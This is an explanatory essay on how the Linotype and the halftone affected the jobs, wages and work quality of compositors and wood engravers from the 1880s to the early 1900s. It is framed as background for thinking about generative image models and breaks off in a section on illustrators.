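# How earlier tools that automated printing and design crafts changed jobs, prices and quality, and what this suggests for generative image models

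## How pages and pictures were made by hand, and how quality can be judged

Since the 1880s, inventions have taken over much skilled work in printing and graphic design. The Linotype, a keyboard machine that casts whole lines of type from molten metal, replaced most typesetting by hand. The halftone, a printing plate made by photographing a picture through a screen that turns its tones into dots of different sizes, replaced most engraving of pictures. Phototypesetting, which projects images of letters onto film or photographic paper, replaced metal type. From the mid-1980s, desktop publishing let people design and typeset pages on a personal computer. Stock images, made in advance and licensed to many buyers, took over part of the work of commissioned illustrators and photographers. The latest tools are generative image models, AI systems trained on large numbers of existing pictures to make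 new ones from a written description.

Skilled workers often warned that a new tool would destroy their jobs and lower the quality of the work. The outcomes varied considerably between trades. To compare them, we need to know what these workers did before the machines arrived and agree, at least partly, on what makes a printed page or a picture good.

### From manuscript to printed page

In about 1880, at least five kinds of worker helped make an illustrated page, such as a page of an American monthly magazine with a picture among the text.

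The text reached the shop as a manuscript, usually handwritten. A foreman divided it into portions of ten to a hundred lines and gave each portion to a compositor, a worker who set type and arranged it into pages. The compositor stood before two shallow wooden trays, called cases, divided into boxes of metal type. Capitals were in the upper case and small letters in the lower, with the most common letters in the largest boxes, within easy reach. The compositor held a composing stick, a small metal frame adjusted to the width of the column, in the left hand and placed letters in it one at a time with the right.

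In his 1890 London lecture *Type-Composing Machines*, Southward, the editor of a printing trade journal, divided this job into deciphering the copy, punctuating it, setting the types and justifying the lines. Much of this work was mental. Reading bad handwriting could take longer than picking up the letters, and the compositor, not the author, often supplied the punctuation and decided where to break a word at the end of a line.

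Justifying means making every line the same length. Printers wedged the finished page into an iron frame, and a loose line could shed a letter on the press and spoil the sheet. The compositor adjusted each line by changing the blank pieces of metal between the words. Stewart (1919), in *Typesetting*, a primer for American apprentices, gave their widths as fractions of the em, a square whose side is the size of the type. If the em is 60 units wide, the en quad is 30, and the three ordinary spaces are 20, 15 and 12. Suppose a line has eight gaps of 20 units and falls 40 units short. The quick remedy is to put en quads in four of the gaps, making them 50% wider than the other four. A careful compositor would fill four gaps with a 15 and a 12, fill three with two 12s, and leave the last at 20. This also fills the line, and few readers would notice the difference between gaps of 27, 24 and 20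 units, but it takes fourteen pieces of metal instead of four.

Southward estimated that a compositor of ordinary skill set and justified 1,200 to 1,500 letters an hour. After printing, he also had to return every piece of type to its box, which was called distribution. A clever compositor could distribute 5,000 letters an hour. Distribution took roughly a fifth of the working day and reduced the net rate to about 1,000 letters an hour, so a page of 3,000 letters took about three hours of skilled labour. The method had not changed in four and a half centuries, as Southward pointed out, although by then the newest presses drew paper from a roll and delivered it printed, cut and folded.

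Next the shop made a trial print of the type, called a proof. A proofreader compared it with the manuscript and marked the errors. The compositor corrected his own mistakes without further pay, since the piece rate for book work covered setting the type, correcting it and returning it to its cases. Another proof went to the author. The publisher paid for the author's changes, which were slow to make because a few added words could force the compositor to re-space the rest of a paragraph.

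Before 1885 most illustrations in books and magazines were wood engravings, according to *Photography in Engraving on Wood*, an article in the American history journal Commonplace. An artist drew on the face of a boxwood block or, from the 1850s, a photographer printed the picture directly onto it. The engraver then cut across the end grain with a graver, a tool borrowed from metal engraving, and removed whatever was to stay white. In facsimile engraving he cut away the wood on either side of the artist's lines. In white-line engraving he built up the tones with lines of his own, so he had to decide how a hillside or an animal's fur should look in print. The work was slow and expensive, but publishers preferred it to other ways of printing pictures, mainly because the finished block had a raised surface, like type, and could print alongside the text.

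A worker called the maker-up then assembled the type, headings and block into a page. Others arranged the pages so they would be in the right order when the sheet was folded, and locked them into an iron frame. For a long run, the shop usually made an electrotype, a thin copper copy of the page backed with type metal. It could print many thousands of impressions and saved the original block from wear.

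Presswork required a different skill, which the New York printer Theodore Low De Vinne described in *The Growth of Wood-Cut Printing* (Scribner's Monthly, May 1880). A press gives even pressure, but a wood engraving needs heavy pressure on the blacks and light pressure on the thin lines of a sky. The pressman therefore printed a dozen proofs of the picture on thin papers, cut different tones out of five of them, and pasted the five together, exactly aligned, on the cylinder that pressed the sheet against the block. This "overlay" put five thicknesses of paper behind the deepest blacks and progressively fewer behind the lighter tones, down to one behind the palest. More than six thicknesses enlarged the cylinder so much that it no longer struck the block in the right place. The pressman had to do this for every engraving each time it went to press, and no two pressmen did it quite alike.

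### How long the work took to learn

Estimates of how much training a compositor needed differ widely. Stewart thought that an alert boy might learn the layout of the type case in a few hours, and a slower one in days or weeks. After a little practice, an intelligent fifteen-year-old could set type and print it as acceptably as an experienced worker. Yet the traditional apprenticeship usually lasted seven years, and Stewart also said that typesetting was not easily mastered.

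The gap partly reflects real skill. Plain paragraphs were the easy work, and a full compositor could also set tables, title pages, algebra and verse, and knew enough about language to punctuate a bad manuscript. But the gap also came from workers protecting themselves against competition. Pelletier (2026), in *neither boy nor man*, a thesis on the Canadian printing trade press, found that journeymen, the workers who had completed their apprenticeships, used stories, poems and jokes to defend their standing against amateurs, half-trained apprentices and women, whom employers could pay less for much the same work. A long apprenticeship kept these competitors out, even if not every year of it added skill.

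Larger shops had begun to divide the craft among specialists before they had much machinery. Pretzer, in *The Quest for Autonomy and Discipline*, a survey of labour in the American book trades, dates the specialist maker-up to the 1820s and concludes that employers could then pay a worker for a single skill. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953), put the change much later, describing printers who could both set type and run a press as typical until the last years of the nineteenth century. The two accounts probably describe different shops, since small-town newspapers still needed all-round printers long after city book houses had stopped training them.

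Engravers also learned by apprenticeship. William James Linton, who became the leading defender of white-line engraving, started his at sixteen, according to the biographical note in his manual *Wood-Engraving*. A failed attempt to revive hand-press printing suggests how much the pressmen's skill mattered. Skilled hand-pressmen had left the trade when power presses came in. In the 1860s several American publishers grew unhappy with how the machines were printing their best engravings, and one New York printer set up ten hand-presses, but hardly anyone still knew how to use them. By De Vinne's account, about half of the work was as good as a machine's, and the rest was much worse.

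### What "good" can mean

People who argue about whether a tool raised or lowered quality are often talking about different things. Three meanings matter here.

Execution is how well somebody did the work, which shows in even spacing, sharp lines and few errors. A person with a magnifying glass and the manuscript can check most of it. Fitness for use is whether readers can read the result and whether its look suits its message. Originality is whether the design or picture is new rather than a copy or a standard pattern.

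Skilled work at one stage of production does not guarantee a good print. The London publisher Charles Knight founded the Penny Magazine in 1832 and printed its wood engravings by machine, against the advice of the trade. According to De Vinne, his printers found that the most elaborately engraved blocks gave the worst prints. These blocks looked fine in the engraver's own proof but printed grey or muddy on presses with three or fewer inking rollers. Open, sketchy drawing took less skill to engrave, printed more cleanly and pleased readers more.

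A print can also be well executed without being original. In 1879 the engraver Timothy Cole reproduced a Leonardo drawing so closely that the print showed the texture of the chalk, the stains on the paper and its torn edges. Linton did not consider this art at all. He argued in the Atlantic Monthly that year that an engraver should translate a picture into the lines of a new medium, not duplicate it, as Commonplace recounts. Cole and his allies saw exact reproduction as the whole purpose, so greater skill at engraving could not settle the dispute.

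A rowing club's monthly newsletter is a more everyday case. Its execution is poor if names are misspelt and the photograph is smudged. It may still be fit for use if every member can find the date of the next race at a glance, whereas a handsomely set newsletter that buries the date on page three is not. It is original if somebody drew the club's boathouse for the cover, but not if the cover has an ornament that the bowling club also uses. In *The Building of a Book*, De Vinne wrote of a boy with a toy printing press whose admiring friends call his print "good enough for anybody". He meant this as a warning against thinking that printing is easy. The friends' praise is worth little as a judgement of execution, but it may be right as a judgement of fitness, since they are the people who will read the print.

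Judging quality also requires choosing which newsletters to count. One choice is the work made, which is every newsletter that any club produces, including those nobody opens. Another is the work used, which counts what people choose or see, so a newsletter with 500 readers weighs more than one with five. The last is the best work, the few examples that a professional would hold up as a model. Quality can change in one of these groups without changing the same way in the others. For example, a club secretary who used to pin a notice to the boathouse door might start a clumsy newsletter when a cheap new tool arrives. The average execution of the work made would fall, although no existing newsletter had got worse and the club's members were better informed (the arithmetic is in a later section). The work used may hardly change if most people go on reading the same newsletters. The best work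 depends on whether enough experts can still earn a living while they learn.

### Limits of the historical evidence

Evidence about employment is far better than evidence about quality. Unions, employers and governments had practical reasons to count jobs and wages, so the economist George Barnett could study the Linotype's effect on compositors as early as 1904. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that production workers on American newspapers averaged $2.12 an hour in March 1950, against $1.43 in manufacturing as a whole, and it collected union pay scales by trade and city. Nobody kept comparable figures for the evenness of spacing or the sharpness of pictures. The surviving evidence on quality is mostly expert opinion, and many of the experts had something at stake. Linton earned his living by the kind of engraving he defended. De Vinne praised the printing of Scribner's Monthly in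 the magazine itself, which his own firm printed. Southward judged the Linotype unsuitable for good book work in a text that a company selling a rival machine later sent out with its advertising. Their judgments may still have been right, but statements against interest deserve more weight. For example, De Vinne, an advocate of machine printing, conceded that American presses printed large engravings worse between 1850 and 1865 than hand-presses would have done in 1840.

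Taste also changed. The bibliographer Michael Winship, in *Good, But Not So Fast or Cheap*, argues that American printing from the industrial period owes much of its low reputation to a change of fashion at the end of the century, when admirers of the English designer William Morris came to prefer black ink, heavy impression and plain pages. De Vinne's views changed too. In 1880 he praised smooth, dry paper because it gave wood engravings a clean, sharp line. In 1892 he complained to an association of master printers that their colleagues took faint hairlines on dry, highly polished paper for the best workmanship. The first remark was about pictures and the second about printing in general, so they do not flatly contradict each other. But a historian who had only the second might conclude that machine printing had declined in those twelve years, when much of the change was in the standard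 used to judge it.

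## The Linotype and the hand compositors, 1886 to 1904

*The Linotype*, a June 1889 article in Manufacturer and Builder, reports that by that January the US Patent Office had granted 160 patents for machines to set type or return it to its cases. Hand compositors had lost very little work to them. Most of these machines stored ordinary metal type in tubes and released a letter when the operator struck a key. This was quicker than picking letters out of a case, but somebody usually had to justify the lines by hand and, after printing, sort the letters back into the tubes. The printing historian Ellic Howe, quoted in History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, found that the machines were uneconomic unless employers could pay boys or women low wages to do the sorting. The London compositors' union never allowed this, so London printers rarely used them. The American inventor J. W. Paige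 built a machine that set, justified and sorted type automatically. Kjaer's *Productivity of Labor in Newspaper Printing* (1929), a Bureau of Labor Statistics bulletin, recounts that it worked well at the Chicago Herald in 1894 but had about 18,000 parts and proved too complicated.

Ottmar Mergenthaler, an inventor in Baltimore, removed the need to sort type. His Linotype assembled small letter moulds, cast a line of new type from them, and sorted the moulds itself. After printing, the shop melted the type down. The New York Tribune cast its first Linotype line on 3 July 1886.

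### How the machine worked

The operator of an 1889 Linotype sat at a keyboard of 107 keys. A row of upright tubes above the keyboard held brass plates called matrices, with a single character in each tube. Each matrix was an inch and a quarter long and had its character sunk into one edge. Pressing a key released one matrix, which slid down a channel to join the others in the line. The operator inserted a long metal wedge, thin end up, between words. Each matrix also had its character marked on top, so the operator could read the line and replace a wrong letter before casting the line.

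When the line was nearly full, the operator moved a lever and began the next one while the machine finished the first. Clamps closed to the exact width of the column. A plate then pushed all the wedges up together, widening every gap equally until the line filled the space. In the previous section's example, a careful compositor ended with gaps of 27, 24 and 20 units. The wedges would make all eight gaps 25 units.

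The machine then held the row of matrices against a slot in a mould, and a plunger forced molten metal into the slot. The metal cooled into a bar, called a slug, with the whole line of letters raised along one edge. The slugs collected in a tray beside the operator in the order they would print.

The Linotype sorted its used matrices automatically. Each matrix had a V-shaped notch in its top, with teeth in a pattern that differed for every character. An arm raised the used matrices to the top of the machine, where they hung by their teeth from a ridged bar while a carrier moved them along it. The ridges changed along the length of the bar, so that when a matrix reached the tube for its own letter, there were no ridges under its teeth and it fell in.

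Tolbert Lanston of Washington patented a different solution, the Monotype, in 1887. Its keyboard punched holes in a paper ribbon. At the end of each line, a pointer showed the operator which keys to press to set the width of the spaces. The ribbon then went to a separate casting machine, which read it backwards so it got the spacing instructions before the letters. This machine cast every letter and space as a separate piece of type, already in order. Lanston needed several more models to make the Monotype practical, and the early machines suited books and magazines better than newspapers. In January 1904, Linotypes made up nearly nine in ten of the typesetting machines in the territory of the main American printers' union.

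### From 36,000 possible losses to a growing trade

Printers measured output in ems, or type-sized squares, and Kjaer equated 1,000 ems with about 1,500 letters. In one week of April 1889, 33 Linotype operators at the Tribune set about 4.6 million ems, work that had previously taken 90 compositors. The operators' wages came to about 15 cents per 1,000 ems, against 50 cents for setting type by hand. Manufacturer and Builder printed these figures in an article that amounted to an advertisement, and the comparison left out machine rent and the wages of the machinist who maintained the machines. Even so, the saving was large enough to interest publishers of daily papers.

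Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated that the Linotypes in use in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904 could have replaced 36,000 hand compositors. His chapter on the Linotype, first published in 1904, drew on union returns and the manufacturer's production figures. About 7,500 machines were running on 1 January 1904. An operator could set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour, while a hand compositor averaged at most 1,000. Barnett counted each machine as four compositors, which gave 30,000. Because many offices ran two or three shifts, there were about 150 operators for every 100 machines, which raised the total to 45,000. He then reduced it by a fifth because operators worked about eight hours a day, while hand compositors had worked ten.

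He called this the potential displacement, and it assumes that the machines set no more type than people would have set by hand. The actual losses were much smaller. In 1895 the secretary of the New York union reported on 15 offices that had installed 293 Linotypes. The number of printers had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a loss of 544 jobs (36%), or fewer than two for each machine. The secretary also reported that the offices had 396 substitutes, who filled in for absent regulars, before the machines arrived. He gave no later number for them, so the total loss of work may have been greater.

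Barnett gave several reasons for the difference. Between 300 and 400 of the remaining printers were former hand compositors who were still learning to run the machines, and they averaged only 3,445 ems an hour. The offices also wanted more type. Newspapers had been saving money by filling columns with "plate matter", articles they bought as ready-made printing plates, but most offices with machines gave this up and set their own. Editors also became more willing to discard articles already set in type.

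Melbourne's newspapers cut their staff more deeply. According to the Old Treasury Building, a museum in the city, The Age went from 120 staff to 44 at once, a cut of 63%, and The Argus cut its staff to 20. Publishers there installed the machines during the depression of the 1890s, when they were looking for savings and had little reason to print larger papers. The figures for the two cities are not quite comparable, though, because the New York total includes many printers whose work the Linotype did not affect, while the Melbourne figures seem to cover only the composing staff.

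American printers also faced a depression. Linotype production rose from 288 machines in 1892 to 1,076 in 1895, while business was at its worst. In October 1893, a fifth of the members of the small union for German-speaking printers were out of work. Nobody can now separate the jobs lost to the machine in those years from those lost to the depression.

Barnett concluded that after 1897 growing demand more than made up for the losses. Newspaper publishers competed by adding pages, and printers of books and commercial work passed much of the saving on to their customers. A trade journal complained in 1896 that fewer than one in ten firms with typesetting machines were making more profit than before. Barnett's evidence for the recovery in newspaper jobs is weaker than a count, because he relied on the general opinion of printers and publishers that offices which had bought Linotypes in about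 1895 employed as many printers by 1900 as they had before.

Kjaer's later figures support him but also have gaps. The number of wage earners at American newspapers and periodicals rose 40% between 1889 and 1919, then fell slightly as papers merged. This total includes press workers and others, but Kjaer also reported that the trade soon employed more compositors than it had before the Linotype. At one typical newspaper, the average daily issue grew from 12 pages in 1896 to 24 in 1916 and 36 in 1926.

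Kjaer also measured the hours of labour that went into four newspaper pages:

| Year and method | Setting the type | All composing-room work |
|---|---|---|
| 1896, by hand | 350 | 385 |
| 1896, by machine | 57 | no figure |
| 1916, machine and hand, one newspaper | no figure | 204 |
| 1926, machine and hand, the same newspaper | no figure | 145 |
| 1926, machine and hand, average of several newspapers | no figure | 163 |

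The figures for setting type in 1896 come from only ten composing rooms, five using machines and five setting by hand, so only the large differences are informative. The machine cut the time for setting type by a factor of six, but by 1926 it had cut the labour of the whole composing room only by a factor of 2.4, because people still had to read proofs, assemble pages and set some of the type by hand. Operators gained little speed after the first few years. In one office they took 66 hours to set four pages in 1896, 71 in 1916 and 64 in 1926. Most of the saving in typesetting labour therefore came when an office first installed the machines, and publishers could spread its effects over time only by choosing when to buy them.

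### The union's policy

Most of the hand compositors the machine threatened belonged to the International Typographical Union, the main printers' union in the United States and Canada. In 1888, when fewer than 100 typesetting machines were running, the union's convention voted to recognise them. In 1889 it ordered that only "practical printers", meaning trained ones, operate them in union offices. Some members were reluctant to learn how, and in 1890 the convention had to urge them to do so.

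The union made it easier for employers to comply. Beginners produced little in their first weeks, so local branches agreed to lower wages for a limited time, known as "learners' scales". Several large branches bought or rented Linotypes for members to practise on. Although apprentices learned faster than older men, the union kept them away from the machines almost entirely. It did not let them do saleable work on a machine until 1903, and then only in the last three months of their training.

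The union's leaders refused to compete with the machine on price. Its president, Prescott, told the 1894 convention that hand rates would have to fall by 40% to 60%, and that a printer could then live better from almost any unskilled job. Some displaced compositors competed on price anyway. They formed partnerships that sold ready-set type to publishers below the union rate, or they started small newspapers and divided the income. Union branches mostly left them alone out of sympathy.

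Trained printers kept the work, and people disagreed about why. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited the union's strength, and one of the federation's organisers testified that typists would otherwise have taken the jobs. *Manufacturer and Builder* had claimed that anyone of ordinary ability could learn the keyboard in a few weeks, as with a typewriter. Barnett thought skill was more important. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union offices, which were free to hire anyone, also chose printers. The union's share of machine workers rose slightly between 1901 and 1904, to 92.5%, which would be surprising if employers had wanted to stop hiring union printers.

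The work itself also supports Barnett's view. The Linotype took over two of the tasks Southward had listed, justifying and the sorting afterwards, and it turned picking up letters into typing. The operator still had to read bad handwriting, punctuate it and decide where to break a word, and now had to do so several times faster. Barnett's figures on women are less convincing evidence. Women made up only 5% of machine operators, against about 15% of all printers and compositors, which he took as a sign that employers were not replacing men with cheaper labour. But unions could also keep women out. In Melbourne they insisted that only male printers who had served an apprenticeship should run the machines, according to the Old Treasury Building.

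Both explanations are probably partly right. Employers wanted printers for their skill, but they could have trained apprentices, and the union's rules explain why so many of the jobs went to displaced compositors instead. The union kept its control over hiring for more than half a century, until phototypesetting weakened it.

### Hours, pay and the people who lost

The clearest gain for operators was a shorter day. Barnett estimated that between 80% and 90% of union operators worked 48 hours a week or less in 1904, whereas hand compositors on newspapers had usually worked at least ten hours a day. Publishers resisted little because they needed the most workers in the last few hours before printing, and machine typesetting was cheap enough for them to add capacity for that period. Proofreaders and hand compositors in the same offices usually got shorter hours too.

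Pay is harder to compare, because hand compositors had earned a piece rate and most operators earned a weekly wage. Barnett assumed that a hand compositor set 1,000 ems an hour, so he could treat the average day rate in the ten largest American cities in 1891, 39.6 cents per 1,000 ems, as an hourly wage. His table gives an average of 51 cents an hour for operators on day work in 1904, a rise of 29%, but his text puts the rise at about 20%. Neither figure matches the wages he listed for each city, which average 49.1 cents an hour by day and 55.4 cents by night, rises of 24% and 25%. Because the working day was a fifth shorter, a day's pay hardly changed, from $3.96 for ten hours by hand to $3.93 for eight hours at the machine.

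Even 24% is probably too low. Kjaer put the average speed of hand-setting at about 750 ems an hour, perhaps because he allowed for the time spent returning type to its cases. At that speed a compositor earned about 30 cents an hour, and an operator earned about 65% more. Many operators also earned more than the union minimum. In 1903 the New York union told arbitrators that half of the city's newspaper operators did.

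In exchange, Linotype operators worked under more pressure. Operators agreed that the machine was far more exhausting than setting type by hand. In 1893 the union banned employers from setting quotas, but most newspapers set them anyway, and the union dropped the ban ten years later. In New York the minimum for a competent operator rose from 18,000 ems per eight-hour day in 1894 to 24,000 in 1904.

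The main losers were older compositors who could not reach these speeds. Employers had divided the labour so that they could pay for a single skill, and many of these men had spent years setting only plain text, the work that the Linotype did best. They lacked the skill to move to advertisements or tables. Some moved to small towns that had no machines yet, and others left printing. The union had no unemployment benefit, so it shared out work. Displaced men served as substitutes in the remaining hand offices, and in several cities the union limited every member to five days a week. Barnett doubted that a benefit would have helped the oldest men for long, because the trade had no place left for them.

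Prospects improved for the printers who stayed. Employers had profited from apprentices because boys could soon set plain text at low wages. Once the machine set plain text, employers had less reason to hire more apprentices than the trade would later need. By 1904 the "tramp" printers, who had moved from city to city looking for work, had almost disappeared except in small towns.

### Better spacing, harder corrections

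The Linotype improved print quality in some ways. Its wedges spaced the words in each line evenly, which a hand compositor could match only with time and care. It also cast new letters for every job, while hand shops kept using worn type. Howe noted that the new letters gave newspapers better stereotype plates, the metal copies of whole pages that went on the press.

The Linotype made corrections more awkward. A hand compositor could replace a single letter, but a Linotype operator had to set and cast the whole line again even to add a missing comma, and could introduce a new error in doing so. If an author added several words, the operator might have to recast every line to the end of the paragraph. Early machines also handled only small type, so compositors continued to set headlines and display advertisements by hand.

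The matrices also limited letter design. In hand-set type the top of an *f* can hang over the letter beside it. On the Linotype each letter had to fit within the thickness of its own piece of brass, so designers had to shorten the hook of the *f*. Later matrices had two characters each, often a roman letter and its italic, and both had to be the same width. Italics are normally narrower, so Linotype italics tended to look stretched or loosely spaced. The Monotype cast letters one at a time, so it avoided both the recasting and the shared widths. It had a milder restriction, which was that every width had to be a whole number of units, with eighteen units to the em.

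The best-known protest against the printing of the period came from William Morris, who founded the Kelmscott Press in London in 1891. His Arts and Crafts movement was a reaction against industrialisation and the poor workmanship its members blamed on it, according to *Case one*, a Queen's University Library exhibition page on the press. The Linotype had reached Britain only in 1889, and Morris did not mention it in the note on his aims that opens *The Art and Craft of Printing* (1902). He objected to commercial printing as a whole, including its narrow letters, badly placed margins and loose spacing. He wanted the spaces between words to be as equal as possible and no wider than necessary. The Linotype made the spaces in a line equal automatically, but their width still depended on the operator, and in a narrow newspaper column one long word could leave wide gaps in the line above.

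Morris printed on hand-made linen paper with hand-presses, using types he had designed himself, but he also used some modern methods. He studied fifteenth-century Venetian type in photographic enlargements, and his press printed its repeated ornaments from electrotypes. It produced 52 works in seven years, most of them in editions of a few hundred copies. Many of the smaller books cost two guineas (£2 2s), though some were cheaper, such as a lecture on Gothic architecture at two shillings and sixpence. The most ambitious work, an illustrated Chaucer of 1896, cost 120 guineas on vellum or £20 on paper, which was about four weeks' pay for a New York Linotype operator on the union's 1904 day scale. Hardly anyone disputes the Chaucer's execution, but its fitness for use is less certain. In *July 30*, an article in the Alexander S. Lawson Archive, a printing historian calls the book magnificent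 as craft but is much less sure of it as something to read.

Few people could buy these books, but many printers copied them. American firms reworked Morris's roman type and sold it under names such as "Jenson", after the Venetian printer Nicolas Jenson, whose letters Morris had studied. In 1898 Sydney Cockerell, who wrote the press's history, thought it strange that nobody had reproduced Jenson's own type. Monotype came close in 1929 with Centaur, which the American designer Bruce Rogers had modelled on Jenson's type. By then the British Monotype company, with the typographer Stanley Morison as adviser, was reviving a series of older designs for machine setting, including Garamond (1922), Baskerville (1923) and Bembo (1929).

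These typefaces brought some of what Morris wanted to ordinary books. A hand printer had to buy enough metal type in every size to fill many pages, but a shop with a Monotype could cast as much as it needed from one set of matrices. Once the company had paid for a good design, using it cost a printer little more than using a bad one. But Garamond appeared 28 years after the first practical Monotype, so the books of the 1890s are a poor guide to what the machine could eventually do.

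## The halftone and the wood engravers

The Linotype mechanized typesetting but not illustration. Through most of the 1880s, a magazine that wanted to print a photograph beside its text still needed an engraver to cut the picture into boxwood. The halftone replaced most of that work within about ten years. Printers' jobs recovered after the Linotype, but most wood engravers had to find other work.

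### Turning greys into lines

A printing press puts down black ink or nothing, so it cannot print grey directly. The engraver imitated grey with black and white marks too small to notice at reading distance. Each cut printed white, so thin cuts set far apart gave a dark grey, while wider or closer cuts gave a lighter one. The engraver could also pick out tiny white triangles with the point of the tool. For a clear sky or the side of a steam engine, he used a ruling machine to help cut long parallel lines.

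An engraver could make the same grey with many patterns of line and had to choose one. Lines that curve round a cheek make it look round, while straight lines of the same darkness flatten it. Wagner (1995), in *The Graver, the Brush, and the Ruling Machine*, a study of how American engravers trained, quotes Hiram Merrill, who often spent half a day planning the size, direction and variety of the lines for an important subject. Apprentices learned mainly by looking at the older men's blocks, sometimes while the men were at dinner. As a result, shops developed recognisable habits, and critics called one Boston firm's overused wavy line "Andrew's wiggle".

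Weekly papers could not wait for one man to finish a large picture. Barnhurst and Nerone (2000), in *Civic Picturing vs. Realist Photojournalism*, describe how Frank Leslie's Illustrated Newspaper bolted small blocks of boxwood together to make a large one. A head engraver cut the outlines across the whole surface. The shop then took the block apart and gave the pieces to specialists in subjects such as faces or buildings. At Harper's Weekly, eight engravers could finish a page overnight this way. Merrill, who was one of them, did not remember the quality suffering much.

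### From the screen to the plate

The halftone also breaks grey into small marks, but with optics and acid. The English photographer William Henry Fox Talbot patented a gauze screen for the purpose in 1852, but usable screens took another thirty years. In the mid-1880s Frederic Ives of Philadelphia cemented together two sheets of glass ruled with parallel lines, so that the lines crossed at right angles and formed a grid of tiny clear squares. In 1893 Max Levy worked out how to manufacture such screens commercially.

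Stulik and Kaplan (2013), in *Halftone*, a guide for photograph conservators, explain how printers used halftone screens. The operator photographed the picture through the screen, which stood a short distance in front of the light-sensitive plate. Each opening in the screen cast a spot of light on the plate, brightest in the middle and fading towards the edge. A white collar in the picture sent a lot of light through the screen, so it made large black dots on the negative, while a black coat sent little and made small ones.

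The operator then laid this negative over a metal plate with a light-sensitive coating. Light passed through the clear parts of the negative and hardened the coating beneath them. Water washed away the soft coating, and acid ate into the bare metal. The etching was done in stages because uninterrupted acid would also eat sideways under the dots. The metal under the hardened coating stayed at its original height and took the ink. Nearly all of the surface remained in the coat, but only small points remained in the collar. The finished plate could print alongside type, as a wood engraving could.

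A screen with 150 lines to the inch makes 22,500 dots in a square inch, and from about 30 centimetres the eye blends them into smooth tones. A screen with 50 lines makes only 2,500, and readers can see the individual dots. Fine screens needed smooth, coated paper. On rough newsprint the ink filled the gaps between small dots, so newspapers had to use coarse screens, which lost detail.

Even on good paper, early halftones looked flat. Small dots remained in the whites, so a white shirt printed pale grey, and the dots in the shadows ran together. *Engraving for Magazines*, an 1893 article in the Detroit Free Press, was based on an interview with the art director of the Century (formerly Scribner's Monthly). It reported that a wood engraver could represent most of the 40 or 50 tones in a good watercolour, while a halftone could reproduce only five or six.

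The Century was famous for its wood engravings, and the numbers seem to be an impression rather than a measurement. They can be checked by measuring how dark each patch is in surviving prints of the same picture made both ways, though the result would depend on the screen and the paper. Stopping Time Art's *Wood Engraving Versus Metal Engraving* goes further, claiming that wood engraving could give subtler tones than any dot screen. That may be true of the coarse screens used in newspapers, but is much harder to believe of the finest screens, which had 400 lines to the inch.

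Publishers paid engravers to correct the flatness of halftones by working on the plates. The engravers burnished the areas that should print darkest and cut the dots out of the areas that should print white. Many "photographic" pictures of the 1890s were therefore partly the work of wood engravers.

### Prices and the number of pictures

Most accounts take their prices from Frank Luther Mott's history of American magazines. Wagner cites his figures for 1893, when a halftone cost less than $20 and a full-page wood engraving $300, a ratio of at least fifteen to one. The Detroit Free Press gave $30 and $200 in the same year, a ratio of less than seven to one. In his 1954 essay *The Magazine Revolution and Popular Ideas in the Nineties*, Mott wrote that the halftone cost a tenth as much. The figures are probably for different grades of work. The best engravers earned about $40 a week in the 1880s,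 so $300 would have paid one of them for more than seven weeks. By any of these figures, publishers saved at least 85% by using halftones.

The saving mattered most to magazines with few readers. At the Detroit Free Press's prices, ten wood engravings for an issue would cost $2,000 and ten halftones $300. Switching to halftones would save a magazine that prints 200,000 copies less than a cent a copy, but it would save one that prints 10,000 copies 17 cents a copy. In the 1890s new monthlies such as McClure's and Munsey's sold for ten cents, when established ones cost 25 or 35 cents. Mott considered the halftone the main technical reason for the lower prices, but he also credited the growth of national advertising and a depression that made readers careful with money.

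Counts of pictures per issue are patchy. The first issue of Harper's New Monthly Magazine, in June 1850, had eight woodcuts, according to Wonham's *Illustrations and Cartoons*. But Barnhurst and Nerone found, in a sample of issues from 1856 to 1901, that the big illustrated weeklies had pictures on about half their pages when engravers were still cutting all of them. These papers had less room to add pictures than publications that had never been able to afford engravers.

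Newspapers may soon provide better numbers. Lee (2020), in *The Newspaper Navigator Dataset*, used a machine-learning model to find the photographs, illustrations, cartoons and maps on 16.3 million pages of historic American newspapers, so historians can now count the photographs per page in each year. Buccalon and Sun (2026), in *Viral Images*, searched 1.5 million of these photographs for reprints and found many that had circulated among different papers, as stock photographs later would. A simple count would therefore overstate the variety of what readers saw.

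### What became of the engravers

In 1870 the United States had about 400 wood engravers, and the number was rising fast. Merrill, a wheelwright's son who wanted to be a painter, chose the trade because people told him it paid well. He began his apprenticeship in 1882 at two dollars a week and joined Harper's in 1890. By 1894 Harper's had dismissed about half its engravers. The depression may have hastened the dismissals, but this time the work did not return when the economy recovered. In 1900 there were still 145 wood engraving firms, but they had much less work, most of it for advertisements and catalogues.

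Merrill kept his job by learning to retouch halftones. A British trade annual named him one of the best halftone engravers in America, but he found the work dull and missed the company of the old shop. Wonham writes that improvements to the process later made retouching by hand unnecessary. This took time. The International Textbook Company's (1909) manual for advertising students still had a section on painting and tooling halftones, as well as about five pages on wood engraving.

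Other engravers moved into art. Alice Barber Stephens had a thirty-year career as an illustrator, and William Closson became a painter. Timothy Cole spent 27 years in Europe engraving old master paintings for the Century. Engravers with little training in art had to look for work elsewhere, and Wagner found that even some very skilled engravers never found steady work again. Nobody counted how many took each path. The careers historians can reconstruct are mostly those of engravers who left memoirs, sketchbooks or admirers, and who were probably luckier than average.

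Engraving shops rarely took women as apprentices, but by 1880 more than 200 had learned wood engraving at an independent women's school and its successor at Cooper Union in New York. Most worked from home. In 1890 Cooper Union replaced the course with one in pen-and-ink drawing for photographic reproduction. In London, the social investigator Charles Booth judged that no occupation had suffered more from new inventions than wood engraving, according to COVE's *Wood Engraving Industry Replaced by Photomechanical Processes*. When the engraver Clemence Housman lost her job, her employer owed her £100 in wages. She was exceptionally skilled and had a brother who designed books, and she found work with publishers of fine editions.

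Compositors had been able to use most of their skills on the Linotype. The halftone, however, replaced the engraver's central skill of turning tones into lines, and the new work required people who understood cameras and acid. Retouching used the engraver's tools but much less of his judgement.

### Illustrators and their originals

Illustrators had often disliked what engravers did to their work. The Detroit Free Press told of an artist who drew a field of daisies seen through a knothole in a fence. The engraver, an eminent man with failing eyesight, mistook the daisies for a rushing river and engraved a river. When artists drew directly on the block, the engraver destroyed the drawing as he worked, so nobody could prove how much he had changed. Photographing pictures onto the block preserved the originals for comparison, but readers still saw the engraver's version.

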